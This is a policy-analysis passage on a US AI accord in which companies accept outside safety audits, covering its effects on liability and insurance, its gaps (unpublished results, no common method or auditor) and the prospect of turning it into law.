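Companies currently do much of their own safety testing, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes outside evaluators as an extra layer of scrutiny. Outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, so this scrutiny does help. Mark Zuckerberg, who was unenthusiastic about an industry-wide slowdown, called the Accord "a significant positive step". Leaders who reject limits on the pace of development may still accept audits, which would make audits easier to introduce.

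Audits could also make liability and insurance work better. Insurers could use auditors' findings to see what precautions developers take and charge careful developers less. If a board committee received a report about a dangerous fault and did nothing, victims would find it much easier to prove negligence. Developers would therefore have a selfish reason to fix reported faults, even though the Accord has no penalties.

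Credible audits might also make rivals less suspicious of one another, because they could show OpenAI how careful its competitors are. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. Business Standard notes that the Accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so each company can choose its own. A developer might prefer an evaluator who finds little, especially if a bad report could become evidence in court.

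The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of them by law. Illinois now has an audit law. A legal duty would stop a developer from dropping its audits when they became inconvenient, but Gan points out that even if the Accord's four layers became law, each company would still choose its own speed.
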